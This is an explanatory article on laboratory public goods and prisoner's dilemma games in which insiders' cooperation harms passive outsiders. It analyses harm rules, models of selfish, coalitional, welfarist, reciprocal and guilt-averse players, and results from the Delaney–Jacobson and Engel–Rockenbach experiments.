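# Public goods and prisoner's dilemma games in which cooperation harms outsiders

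## What is a dilemma in which cooperation harms outsiders?

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. Researchers usually treat cooperation as the good outcome and study how groups can reach it. In some dilemmas, however, cooperation harms people outside the group. Suppose that each household in an upstream village can pay towards a dam. The dam would water every field in the village, including those of households that paid nothing, so each household has a reason to let its neighbours pay. If enough households pay anyway, the village gets its dam, but farms downstream lose water they would have kept if the villagers had failed to cooperate.

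Price-fixing has the same structure. Firms earn more if they all keep prices high than if they all compete, but each could earn still more by undercutting the others. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, describe a cartel of the world's five largest producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed. One member said on tape, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." The producers cooperated well enough to double the world price for several years, and overcharged their customers by an estimated 140 million US dollars.

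Experimenters study such cases in the laboratory by adding an outsider to a standard social dilemma. The outsider is a person or institution whose payoff depends on the players' choices but who has no move in the game. The players, who choose whether to cooperate and who share the gains, are the insiders. Economists call the loss they impose on the outsider a negative externality, meaning a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction or group. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, call oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, the "quintessential illustration" of the problem.

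### The two basic games

Most of the experiments build on one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The game has four payoffs: the reward R for each player if both cooperate, the punishment P for each if both defect, the temptation T for a player who defects against a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S for that cooperator. It is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many researchers also require that 2R > T + S. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that this condition ensures the two players earn the most in total when both cooperate.

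*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (Haucap, Heldman and Rau, 2022) used a version in which cooperating means setting a high price and defecting means setting a low one. Two players who both set the high price get €14 each, and two who both set the low price get €10 each. If they choose differently, the one with the low price gets €16 and the other gets €8. Whichever price the partner sets, a player earns €2 more by setting the low price (€16 instead of €14, or €10 instead of €8), so a player who cares only about money defects. Two such players earn €20 between them, instead of the €28 they would have earned by cooperating.

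The linear public goods game extends the problem to larger groups and lets people cooperate by degrees. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common fund, which pays every player the same amount per unit, whoever contributed it. The usual formula, as in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), is

payoff of player i = e − cᵢ + m(c₁ + … + cₙ)

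where e is the endowment, cᵢ is what player i contributes and m is the return that each player gets from one unit in the fund. The dilemma requires m to lie between 1/n and 1. Below 1, a contributor gets back less than the unit contributed; above 1/n, the group as a whole gets back more.

Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, gave each of four players 20 tokens per round. A token was worth 2 cents to a player who kept it, while a token in the fund paid 1 cent to each of the four players, so m = 1/2 = 0.5. Each player earns 40 cents if everyone keeps all their tokens and 80 cents if everyone contributes them all. But if one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, that player earns 100 cents (40 from the kept tokens and 60 from the fund), and the contributors earn 60 cents each.

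People in laboratories cooperate in single-round games even when they are anonymous and will never meet again, though purely self-interested players who understood the games would not. Delaney and Jacobson report that in the public goods experiments John Ledyard surveyed in 1995, contributions ranged from 31 to 68 per cent of the endowment in the first round and from 9 to 19 per cent in the last. Some of this cooperation may come from confusion about the rules. Much of it seems to be conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if others are expected to cooperate or have already done so. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr devised the standard test in 2001 by asking people how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution of the others. About half of their subjects gave more the more the others gave, and about a third gave nothing regardless. Thöni and Volk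 (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and free-riding was frequent.

Conditional cooperation helps a group solve its own problem, but it may work against outsiders. This is because insiders can repay each other's contributions, while an outsider has no move with which to earn or return a kindness.

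### When the harm outweighs the gain

Delaney and Jacobson added two outsiders to their public goods game, each of whom lost 3 cents for every token in the fund. For each token, the contributor gives up 2 cents and each of the four insiders, including the contributor, receives 1 cent, so the insiders gain 2 cents as a group. The two outsiders lose 6 cents between them, so each token reduces total earnings by 4 cents. If all four insiders contribute everything, they gain $1.60 together in that round, and the outsiders lose $4.80.

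Cooperation of this kind is net-harmful: it costs outsiders more than it gains insiders. If each outsider had lost only half a cent per token, the same contribution would have cost the outsiders 1 cent and gained the insiders 2, and cooperation would have been net-beneficial. With these payoffs the break-even point is a loss of 1 cent per outsider. More generally, a contributed token is net-harmful when

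(number of outsiders × loss per outsider) > (number of insiders × return per insider) − private return

The insiders' own payoffs are the same whether the outsiders lose 3 cents, half a cent or nothing. This makes the design useful, because if contributions change when an outsider is added, the insiders' monetary incentives cannot be the cause.

The distinction matters because cooperation can harm outsiders without lowering total welfare. In the public goods game in *We Are Not Alone* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2009), contributions hurt bystanders in some versions but produced a net benefit in every version. Someone who wanted the largest total payoff for everyone, bystanders included, would have contributed in that game but not in Delaney and Jacobson's. Outside the laboratory, a dam may produce more than it destroys, while a cartel in a textbook market lowers total welfare. The extra money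 buyers pay goes to the sellers, but buyers also give up some purchases because of the higher price, and no seller recovers that loss.

### Four harm rules

Experiments also differ in which combinations of choices hurt the outsider. In Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, each token contributed harms the outsiders, so an insider can reduce the harm by contributing less. A player who contributes 10 tokens instead of 20 saves each outsider 30 cents, whatever the other insiders do.

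Each player in a prisoner's dilemma either cooperates or defects, so the experimenter must decide how much harm the outsider suffers when only one player cooperates. Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, reports an experiment, run with Christoph Engel, in which the outsider suffered the full harm if at least one insider cooperated. This rule follows a simple model of price competition. If one firm keeps to the cartel price and its rival charges slightly less, the rival takes the whole market, but buyers still pay almost the cartel price, so they are protected only if both firms engage in a price war.

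The payoffs in that experiment were T = €10, R = €5, P = €2.45 and S = €0, with a harm of €0.30, €2.10 or €4.80. Two defectors earned €4.90 together, and any other combination gave the insiders €10 together, a gain of €5.10. Cooperation therefore produced a net gain of €0.30 even at the highest level of harm, although the harm was meant to represent the loss of total welfare that a cartel causes. Because 2R equals T + S, an insider whose partner is already cooperating changes neither the insiders' total nor the outsider's loss by cooperating too, and only moves €5 to the partner.

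Haucap and colleagues also meant their game to represent cartels, as well as accounting fraud and tax evasion inside a company, but they chose the opposite rule, under which the outsider is harmed only if both insiders cooperate. Under this rule, a cartel exists only once both firms have joined it. The outsider started with €6 and lost €3 if both players set the high price. Joint cooperation gained the insiders €8, for a net benefit of €5 after the outsider's loss. Zhurakhovska used the same rule in a later stage of her experiment and gave the example of a strike, since one worker who stops work alone does no damage.

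Johnsen and Kvaløy used a fourth rule, under which the outsider loses a benefit with each act of cooperation. Their players earned 40 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Each defection also sent 25 units to a student organisation at the players' university, so the organisation received 50 units from two defectors and nothing from two cooperators. Compared with joint defection, joint cooperation gained the players 30 units in total and cost the organisation 50, so it was net-harmful by 20.

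In arithmetic this resembles harm per unit contributed, because each act counts separately. But the harm is described differently, since the organisation goes without a gift while Delaney and Jacobson's outsiders lose money, and people may not treat the two alike. Delaney and Jacobson cite several experiments in which subjects behaved less generously when preventing a public bad than when providing a public good. The student organisation is also not entirely an outsider, because all students at the university, including the players, are members.

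### How much harm does one person's cooperation add?

An insider who wants to know what cooperating will do to the outsider has to consider what the partner will do. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates, and let H₀, H₁ and H₂ be the outsider's loss when neither, one or both of the insiders cooperate. If the partner cooperates, one's own cooperation raises the loss from H₁ to H₂. If the partner defects, it raises the loss from H₀ to H₁. The expected harm that one's own cooperation adds is therefore

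p(H₂ − H₁) + (1 − p)(H₁ − H₀)

If a single cooperator is enough to cause the full harm h, then H₁ and H₂ both equal h, the first term vanishes, and the result is (1 − p)h, because one's own cooperation adds harm only if the partner defects. If harm requires both players to cooperate, H₁ is zero and H₂ is h, so the result is ph. If each act of cooperation does its own damage h, both differences equal h, and the result is h regardless of p.

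| Harm rule | Loss if 0, 1 or 2 insiders cooperate | Expected harm added by one's own cooperation | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cooperates | 0, h, h | (1 − p)h | Zhurakhovska, main stage |
| Both cooperate | 0, 0, h | ph | Haucap and colleagues; Zhurakhovska, later stage |
| Each act counts separately | 0, h, 2h | h | Johnsen and Kvaløy; Delaney and Jacobson, per token |

If the harm is €4.80 and an insider is 80 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate, the insider's cooperation adds an expected €0.96 to the outsider's loss under the "at least one" rule, because the harm will probably happen anyway. Under the "both" rule, it adds €3.84. These figures are reversed for an insider who puts the chance at 20 per cent, and they are equal only when the chance is 50 per cent.

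This makes it harder to compare experiments by the size of the harm alone. The harm is €3 in Haucap and colleagues' game and €2.10 at the middle level in Zhurakhovska's. Yet for an insider who thinks a partner has a 20 per cent chance of cooperating, cooperation adds 60 cents of expected harm in the first game and €1.68 in the second. Cooperation adds more expected harm in the first game only when that chance is above about 41 per cent.

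The rule for how many cooperators it takes to cause harm also affects what we can infer from cooperation. Conditional cooperation gives people who expect their partner to cooperate the strongest motive to do the same. If one cooperator is enough to cause harm, someone with that expectation can cooperate and still care about the outsider, because defecting would probably not prevent the harm. If it takes two, the same person could almost certainly prevent the harm by defecting, so cooperating is much stronger evidence of indifference to the outsider.

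Adding an outsider to the game can also lower p, because insiders may expect their partners to hold back for the outsider's sake. Under the "at least one" rule, a lower p increases the expected harm from one's own cooperation, which is a further reason to defect. Under the "both" rule, it reduces that harm. Choices alone don't show whether insiders defect out of concern for the outsider or pessimism about their partner, so both teams also asked insiders what they expected. Zhurakhovska paid them €2 for guessing exactly how many active players in the session had cooperated and €1 for coming within two. Haucap and colleagues paid their active players nothing for their guesses, so that nobody would use a guess to hedge against a bad outcome in the game.

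## What would a selfish, a group-minded and an impartial player do?

Insiders who respond to an outsider's loss must care about something besides their own earnings. We can describe this simply with two weights for each player. A is the value the player puts on 1 cent for another insider, and B is the value the player puts on 1 cent for an outsider, both compared with 1 cent for the player. Someone with A = 0.8 would pay up to 80 cents to get another insider a dollar.

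In Delaney and Jacobson's game, a token costs its contributor 1 cent on balance, gains the three other insiders 1 cent each and costs the two outsiders 3 cents each. To the contributor it is therefore worth

−1 + 3A − 6B

cents, and the player contributes if the result is positive. Without outsiders the last term drops out. If each outsider loses only half a cent, which makes cooperation net-beneficial, the last term shrinks to −B.

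A selfish player has A = B = 0. A coalitional player, who cares about fellow insiders but not outsiders, might have A = 0.8 and B = 0. A welfarist, who weighs insiders and outsiders equally, might have A = B = 0.8. The table shows how much a contributed token is worth to each type of player, in cents.

| Player | No outsiders | Each outsider loses half a cent | Each outsider loses 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
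| Selfish (A = 0, B = 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Coalitional (A = 0.8, B = 0) | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Welfarist (A = 0.8, B = 0.8) | +1.4 | +0.6 | −3.4 |

### Why selfish players and welfarists look alike

When each outsider loses 3 cents, the selfish player and the welfarist both contribute nothing. The selfish player would lose a cent by contributing, and the welfarist would cause six cents of harm for three cents of benefit. A welfarist who cares more about others still contributes nothing, so the two players remain indistinguishable. If A and B both equal w, contributing a token is worth −1 − 3w to the welfarist, which is negative for any positive w.

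Delaney and Jacobson distinguish parochial altruists, who value an insider's gain more than an outsider's, from egalitarian altruists, who care equally about everyone their actions affect. A coalitional player is a parochial altruist who gives outsiders little or no weight, and a welfarist is an egalitarian altruist. Delaney and Jacobson point out that their harmful game separates parochial altruists from free-riders but groups egalitarian altruists with free-riders.

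The harmful game alone cannot distinguish selfish players from welfarists, because neither type contributes. Suppose that a third of players are selfish, a third coalitional and a third welfarist. One third of the tokens end up in the fund. The same happens if two thirds of players are selfish, one third are coalitional and nobody cares about outsiders. In a game without outsiders, two thirds of the first population contribute, but only one third of the second. So a test of whether people (or AI agents) are impartial has to pair the harmful game with a harmless one. A selfish player contributes in neither, a coalitional player in both, and a welfarist only in the harmless one.

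Contributing in the harmful game reveals more about a player's motives than refusing does. A player contributes only if A exceeds 1/3 + 2B, so a contributor who doesn't wish outsiders ill must value each insider more than twice as much as each outsider. Alternatively, a contributor might dislike outsiders, a possibility that Delaney and Jacobson mention. A player with A = 0 and B = −0.2 would contribute in the harmful game, at a value of +0.2 cents per token, and keep everything in the harmless one.

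Even a player's choices in both games do not prove that the player is a welfarist. A player with A = 0.8 and B = 0.3 cares far more about insiders than outsiders but, like a welfarist, contributes when there are no outsiders (+1.4) and stops contributing when each outsider loses 3 cents (−0.4). To find B, an experimenter would have to vary the harm and see where the player stops. This player stops once each outsider loses more than about 2.3 cents per token, and the welfarist in the table stops at about 0.9 cents. A completely impartial player, with both weights equal to 1, stops exactly at the break-even loss of 1 cent.

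The same arithmetic works for the prisoner's dilemma. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's game, cooperating with a partner who cooperates costs a player 10 units, gives the partner 28 and costs the student organisation 25. Its value to the player is therefore −10 + 28A − 25B, which is −10 for the selfish player, +12.4 for the coalitional player and −7.6 for the welfarist. If the partner defects, the values are −13, +7 and −13, so selfish players and welfarists defect either way.

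In Haucap and colleagues' price-setting game, where cooperation is net-beneficial, the welfarist switches to cooperating, as the coalitional player does. When the partner sets the high price, doing the same is worth −2 + 6A − 3B euros, which is +0.4 for the welfarist. Cooperation in this game is therefore evidence against selfishness but hardly any evidence of indifference to the outsider.

The formula predicts that each player contributes either all 20 tokens or none, because every token has the same value, but many real players contribute something in between. It also treats each round as if it were the only one. Delaney and Jacobson note that a selfish player may imitate a reciprocator to keep others contributing. In a repeated game, some contributions that harm outsiders may therefore come from players with A = 0 who are protecting their own future earnings, though that motive should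 be gone by the last round.

### Inequity aversion

With fixed weights, it makes no difference who is rich and who is poor. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed instead that people dislike unequal outcomes, and in particular outcomes in which they themselves have more or less than others. A player's utility is

own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

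where the averages run over all the other players. Being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α, and β is less than 1, since nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead.

If all four insiders in Delaney and Jacobson's game without outsiders are contributing everything, a player who holds back one token gains 1 cent and the others lose 1 cent each, which puts the player 2 cents ahead of each of them. Being ahead lowers the player's utility by 2β, so holding back is worthwhile only if β is below one half. A player with a higher β will match the others' contributions but won't contribute alone, because that means falling behind. Fehr and Schmidt's results imply that, in a group of four with these returns, a single player with β below one half is enough to leave zero contributions as the only equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing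 only their own choice).

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, harm to outsiders affects insiders' choices only if insiders compare themselves with outsiders. Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of reference group an empirical question. For laboratory games, they assume that the group consists of the subjects playing against each other, which excludes outsiders because they do not play.

If inequity-averse players also compare themselves with the outsiders, their choice depends on how much money the outsiders have. Suppose first that the outsiders are poorer than the insiders. A player who holds back a token still moves 2 cents ahead of each of the three other insiders, but the player's lead over each of the two outsiders shrinks by 2 cents, because the outsider keeps 3 cents and the player gains only 1. Averaged over the five other people, the player's lead grows by 0.4 cents. Holding back therefore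 changes the player's utility by 1 − 0.4β cents, which is positive because β is below 1, so every inequity-averse player contributes nothing.

If the outsiders are richer, holding back puts the player another 2 cents behind each of them, and the inequality lowers the player's utility by 1.2β + 0.8α in total. For a player with α = 1 and β = 0.5, this is 1.4, more than the one cent gained by holding back, so the player goes on contributing as long as the other insiders do. Delaney and Jacobson make the same prediction in words: inequity aversion discourages contributions unless insiders believe that the outsiders started with more. An inequity-averse player may even contribute *because* contributing takes money from outsiders, which a welfarist would never do.

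Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a related theory in 2000, in which people compare their own payoff with the average rather than with each other person's payoff. Without outsiders, contributing a token moves a player who earns more than the average 1.5 cents closer to it, because the player loses 1 cent and the average rises by half a cent. With two outsiders in the comparison, the token lowers the average by two thirds of a cent, so the player gets only a third of a cent closer and has a much weaker reason to contribute.

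Johnsen and Kvaløy write that both theories suggest collusion will be harder to sustain when it hurts the public, because it then reduces the social surplus. That is a welfarist's reason, but neither theory gives any weight to total surplus. Their predictions depend on who is better off than whom. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's experiment the outsider is an organisation, and it is hard to say whether a student would feel richer or poorer than an organisation.

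### Why a passive outsider cannot earn reciprocity

Reciprocity means being kind to people who are kind and unkind to people who are unkind. Matthew Rabin produced the first formal model of it, for two-player games, in 1993. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) extended the idea to larger groups and to games in which people move in turn.

Both models measure a person's kindness against what they could have done instead. Player j's kindness to player i is the payoff that j believes i will get from j's choice, minus the midpoint between the most and the least that j could have given i. The least excludes wasteful options that would hurt everyone. In Delaney and Jacobson's game, each insider can add between 0 and 20 cents to another insider's earnings, so the midpoint is 10 cents. Contributing all 20 tokens is a kindness of +10, and contributing none is a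 kindness of −10.

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, player i's utility is i's own payoff plus, for every other player j, the product

Y × (i's kindness to j) × (j's kindness to i, as i sees it)

where Y measures how much i cares about reciprocity. The product is positive if both are kind or both are unkind. If each of the three other insiders contributes g tokens, one more token from player i is worth −1 + 3Y(g − 10). A player with Y = 0.1 contributes only if the others give more than about 13 tokens each. This is a form of conditional cooperation.

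An outsider with no move has, in effect, one option, so the most and the least that the outsider could have given player i are the same amount, which is also the midpoint. The outsider's kindness is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero, however large Y is and however much the outsider loses. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger make the same point about a player left with a single option, who is neither kind nor unkind in taking it. Rabin's definition differs from theirs in which options it ignores as wasteful, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) defend their version in *Modelling Kindness*, but the difference can't matter for a person who has only one option.

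An insider who contributes everything is unkind to the outsiders, but in the theory, being unkind to someone who has been neither kind nor unkind doesn't lower a player's utility. A reciprocator should therefore behave exactly like a coalitional player who knows what the other insiders are doing.

Outsiders can still matter indirectly, by changing what players expect of each other. If a player with Y = 0.1 expected the others to give 15 tokens each, but now thinks they will give 12 for the outsiders' sake, the value of a token falls from +0.5 to −0.4 cents and the player stops contributing. A few welfarists could therefore cause a large drop in contributions among people who don't care about outsiders. Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt's model, as Johnsen and Kvaløy describe it, also allows the opposite, because a player who expected defection gives more weight to the interests of a partner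 who cooperates.

There are two qualifications. First, Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, model people as responding to outcomes as well as to the intentions behind them, and apply the model to the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no move. In such a model, a passive outsider can receive some consideration because of what the outsider has, though not because of anything the outsider did. Second, players may be influenced by history outside the laboratory. Some of the students in Johnsen and Kvaløy's experiment may have felt they owed their student organisation something for its services.

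### Guilt towards people who have no move

Unlike reciprocity, guilt can motivate a player to benefit someone who has done nothing. In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) define a player as letting another person down if the player's choice leaves that person with less than he or she expected. The player's utility falls by the size of the letdown times a guilt sensitivity, θ. Their later survey, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020), gives the example of a traveller tipping a taxi driver. The driver makes no choice in the game, but a traveller with θ above 1 tips exactly what the traveller believes the driver expects.

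In the public goods game, guilt can discourage both keeping a token and contributing it. Keeping a token lets down three insiders by 1 cent each if they were counting on it, while contributing it lets down two outsiders by 3 cents each if they expected to keep their money. Guilt therefore acts like the weights A and B, but only when other people have these expectations.

Suppose a player has θ = 0.8 towards everyone, and everyone, outsiders included, expects full contributions. Each outsider expects to lose $2.40 in the round, so contributing lets no outsider down, while holding back disappoints the insiders. Contributing a token is then worth +1.4 cents to the player, who contributes. A welfarist with the same equal concern for everyone would refuse. If everyone instead expects zero contributions, contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally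 that, in simultaneous-move games without chance, any equilibrium among selfish players in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when the players feel guilt.

They also describe a second kind, guilt from blame, in which a player minds being thought responsible. Their example is structured almost like a cartel with a victim. Cleo has $2 and no move, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal from her. If one of them steals, the thief gets $2; if both do, they get $1 each; either way Cleo is left with nothing. When θ lies between 1 and 2, ordinary guilt can sustain an equilibrium in which both abstain, because a thief who takes $2 feels more than $2 worth of guilt. Guilt from blame is not enough, because Cleo sees only that her money is gone and cannot be sure who took it, so at least one of them could steal and expect no more than half the blame. With four insiders drawing on one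 fund, each one's share of the blame could be smaller still.

Players may also give outsiders less weight from the start. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote psychologists who say the typical cause of guilt is harm to a "relationship partner", and fellow insiders are closer to that description than strangers in another room.

### A rule against doing harm

Some players may follow a rule such as "do not take money from people who have no say" instead of weighing gains against losses. A player with this rule and A = 0.8 contributes when there are no outsiders and stops when there are, just as the welfarist does in the 3-cent game. If each outsider loses half a cent, the welfarist contributes because the insiders gain more than the outsiders lose, but the rule-follower still refuses.

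A rule against harming outsiders can forbid different choices depending on its wording. In some games, one cooperator is enough to cause all the damage. If a player's partner is sure to cooperate in such a game, a rule against making things worse allows the player to cooperate too, but a rule against taking part in harm does not. A rule against taking money might not cover Johnsen and Kvaløy's game, in which cooperators only withhold a donation.

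### Changes to the game that would separate the motives

In the 3-cent game, selfish players, welfarists and rule-followers contribute nothing, as do inequity-averse players who think the outsiders are poorer. Coalitional players contribute, and so do reciprocators if their fellow insiders contribute enough. Guilt-averse players may do either. Each of the following changes should affect the choices of some of these players but not of others who behave similarly in this game.

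| Change to the 3-cent game | Whose choice should change | Whose choice should not |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the outsiders | Welfarist starts contributing | Selfish player |
| Cut each outsider's loss to half a cent | Welfarist starts contributing | Follower of a rule against harm |
| Make the outsiders richer than the insiders | Inequity-averse player may start, if the others contribute | Welfarist |
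| Tell a player that the other insiders will contribute nothing | Reciprocator stops contributing | Coalitional player |
| Tell a player that the outsiders expect to lose the full amount | Guilt-averse player may start, if the insiders expect it | Welfarist |

Delaney and Jacobson also raise the possibility that insiders follow a majority rule, counting people instead of cents. With four insiders and only two outsiders, a player who followed this rule would contribute and look coalitional. If the same loss were spread over six outsiders, at 1 cent each per token, outsiders would outnumber insiders and this player would stop contributing. A coalitional player would still contribute, and the welfarist's sum would stay at −3.4.

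## How far does harm to outsiders reduce contributions to a public good?

In Delaney and Jacobson's harmful public goods game, each contributed token cost the outsiders three times as much as it earned the insiders. Insiders cut their contributions by about half when the outsiders were other players in the same room. When the outsiders sat in another room and made no decisions, insiders contributed almost as much as they did with no outsiders.

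The experiment ran at Georgia State University in 2011 and 2013, with 236 people making decisions in twelve sessions. Each played eight rounds with outsiders and eight without, and half the sessions began with the outsider rounds. Groups of four stayed together for eight rounds and then reshuffled. After every round, players saw what the others in their group had contributed, but never learned who those people were.

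In eight sessions, each group's outsiders were two people drawn at random from the other groups in the room. Nobody knew until the end whether they had been drawn. In the other four sessions, the outsiders were 40 people in a separate room, who answered a short survey for a fixed payment and lost 3 cents of it for every token in the fund.

When all insiders earned the same return from the fund, they contributed 47.30 per cent of their endowment without outsiders and 24.91 per cent with outsiders in the same room (p = 0.001). With outsiders in another room, they contributed 43.39 per cent. This smaller drop could easily be chance, since a gap at least as large would occur about two times in three if outsiders in another room made no difference.

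The restraint saved the outsiders in the room a good deal of money but still left them with a large loss. At a contribution rate of 24.91 per cent, a group contributed about 159 of its 640 tokens over eight rounds, so its members gained $3.19 together and the two outsiders lost $9.57. At 43.39 per cent, the members gained $5.55 and the outsiders lost $16.66.

Much of the difference developed during play. In the first round, insiders contributed 45.38 per cent without outsiders and 41.29 per cent with them, a gap of about 4 points. By the last round, the gap had grown to about 10 points, with contributions of 30.25 and 20.38 per cent. A few insiders may have held back for the outsiders' sake, and conditional cooperators may then have contributed less in response. But Delaney and Jacobson did not ask players what they expected of each other, so this explanation is a guess.

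### Taking turns to benefit

About half of the subjects played a version in which one insider at a time, the "stakeholder", earned 3 cents instead of 1 from every token in the fund. The position rotated in a known order, and each player held it in two of the eight rounds. Delaney and Jacobson had in mind legislators who take turns proposing wasteful projects for their own constituencies.

A stakeholder gives up 2 cents to contribute a token and gets 3 back, so even a selfish stakeholder contributes everything. The other three insiders still lose a cent on each token they contribute, but the stakeholder gets 3 cents from it. Two players can therefore both profit if each contributes when the other is the stakeholder. Each token now gains the insiders 4 cents as a group and still costs the outsiders 6.

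Stakeholders contributed 93 per cent of their endowment when there were no outsiders, 83 per cent when outsiders were in the room and 85 per cent when outsiders were in another room. Only the drop to 83 per cent was significant.

Delaney and Jacobson report that the other insiders' contributions fell by 2.84 percentage points with outsiders in the room, from about 39.1 to 36.29 per cent, and rose by 2.44 points with outsiders in another room, from about 29.3 to 31.71 per cent. The paper's group averages seem to show the opposite, a slight rise in the first case and a fall in the second, because the baseline there, 35.73 per cent, is the average for everyone who played this version without outsiders.

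Comparing people with themselves is fairer. The table does this for everyone except stakeholders, using baselines calculated from the reported changes.

| Insiders' returns | Where the outsiders were | Contribution without outsiders | Contribution with outsiders | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same room | 47.8% | 24.9% | −22.9 |
| Equal | Another room | 46.3% | 43.4% | −2.9 |
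| Rotating | Same room | 39.1% | 36.3% | −2.8 |
| Rotating | Another room | 29.3% | 31.7% | +2.4 |

Only one of the four changes is large. Outsiders in the same room had much less effect when the high return rotated than when returns were equal. This difference was significant when Delaney and Jacobson compared whole groups (p = 0.003).

Favour-trading probably accounts for part of it. Delaney and Jacobson counted a stakeholder as "nice" to a player if the stakeholder had contributed at least the group's usual amount when that player was the stakeholder earlier, and as "mean" otherwise. Without outsiders, players contributed 40 per cent of their endowment when the stakeholder had been nice to them and 36 per cent when the stakeholder had been mean. These shares were 41 and 29 per cent with outsiders in the same room, and 37 and 30 per cent with outsiders in another room, though the last difference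 was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). They found no sign that harm to outsiders made players less willing to return favours.

They also estimated that for each extra token a player contributed on others' turns, the player got back 0.91 tokens on average on his or her own. A returned token is worth 3 cents to a stakeholder and contributing one costs 1 cent, so the average net gain was about 1.7 cents per token contributed, although the returns varied a lot. The instructions did not mention favours, and players seem to have needed time to discover them. In the first set of rounds alone, the estimated repayment was smaller and much less certain.

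In the equal-return game, selfishness and concern for outsiders both favour keeping a token. A stakeholder, by contrast, loses a cent by keeping a token, which spares the outsiders 6 cents and costs fellow insiders 3. Stakeholders contributed 83 per cent of their tokens even when the outsiders were in the room. So insiders kept far more of their tokens when doing so earned them money than when it lost them money. Some players in the equal-return game may have used the outsiders as an excuse to keep money they already wanted to keep. That can't fully explain their restraint, though, because players who harmed people in another room had the same excuse and hardly used it.

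### Was it contact with the outsiders?

Delaney and Jacobson attribute the difference between the two rooms to contact. They compare it to what other experimenters call social distance, and cite studies in which people cooperate more when that distance is smaller. But the contact was slight, because outsiders in the same room were anonymous and players did not know which of the people nearby they were harming.

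The two conditions also differed in who the outsiders were. Outsiders in the same room were players themselves, with the same task and the same kind of earnings as the people who harmed them, while those in another room were answering a survey and could not harm the insiders. There were two outsiders for every four insiders, so if nobody drew the role twice, half of the players in each session were outsiders to another group. Players could not protect themselves by contributing less, because their losses depended on what another group did. Still, people who might be harmed themselves may be readier to think about how it feels, or to ask what would happen if every group contributed. Delaney and Jacobson acknowledge that the chance of being an outsider could increase or reduce restraint, and that players might even have seen the game as a competition between groups, which would tend to raise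 contributions.

If contact with the outsiders were the main cause, it should also have mattered when the high return rotated. When it rotated, stakeholders contributed nearly the same share whether the outsiders were in the room (83 per cent) or elsewhere (85 per cent). The other insiders contributed slightly more when the outsiders were in the room (36 per cent, against 32), the opposite of the effect expected from contact, though the difference was not significant.

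The evidence on outsiders in another room is also limited. Only 40 people, in ten groups, played the equal-return game with them. A rough estimate based on the spread between groups puts the true effect anywhere from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 8. A fall as large as the one in the other condition is therefore unlikely, but the result does not support Delaney and Jacobson's conclusion that insiders who have less contact with outsiders "exhibit no restraint at all".

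Subjects were also not randomly assigned to one kind of outsider or the other. A January 2012 draft by Delaney and Jacobson describes only outsiders in the same room, so the sessions with a second room must have come in January 2013, nearly two years after the experiment began. This may not matter much in the equal-return game, since the two sets of subjects contributed almost the same amount without outsiders. In the rotating game their baselines were ten points apart, which gives some idea of how much groups of this size can differ under identical rules.

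Subjects in several conditions contributed less in their second set of rounds than in their first, so Delaney and Jacobson repeated the analysis with the first set only. The difference between the two kinds of outsiders was then no longer significant in the equal-return game (p = 0.142). This is weak evidence against a difference, because a comparison of five groups with ten could easily miss a real one. The fall in contributions caused by outsiders in the same room remained significant with the smaller sample, and is the best-supported result in the experiment. The explanation by contact has the least support. A cleaner test would put the people answering surveys in the same room as the insiders, or put the other playing groups in a different one.

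### Outsiders who lose, gain or are unaffected

Delaney and Jacobson compared games in which contributions harmed outsiders with games that had no outsiders, so insiders may have reacted to the harm or just to being told that other people were involved. Engel and Rockenbach (2014), in *Give Everybody a Voice!*, included outsiders whose earnings did not depend on what the insiders did.

Each group in the experiment at the University of Erfurt had four insiders and three outsiders, and everyone received 20 points per round. An insider could contribute 0, 10 or 20 points, and each contributed point earned every insider 0.4 points. Depending on the version, each contributed point also lowered every outsider's earnings by 0.2 points, raised them by 0.2 points, or left them unchanged. Nine groups played each version for ten rounds, and roles stayed fixed.

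When contributions were harmful, each point contributed raised the insiders' combined earnings by 0.6 points and lowered the outsiders' combined earnings by the same amount, so the seven people's total was 140 points whatever the insiders did. Engel and Rockenbach chose these numbers to rule out raising the total as a motive for contributing.

Contributions did not differ significantly between any two of the three versions. Insiders contributed roughly a third of their endowment on average. In Engel and Rockenbach's regression, contributions were 0.8 points higher when outsiders lost money than when they were unaffected, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If harm had halved contributions, as it did in the American experiment when outsiders were in the same room, contributions would have been about 3 points lower. The insiders were therefore about as willing to take money from the outsiders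 as to create new money at nobody's expense. The experiment had only nine groups per version, but it would probably have detected a large fall in contributions.

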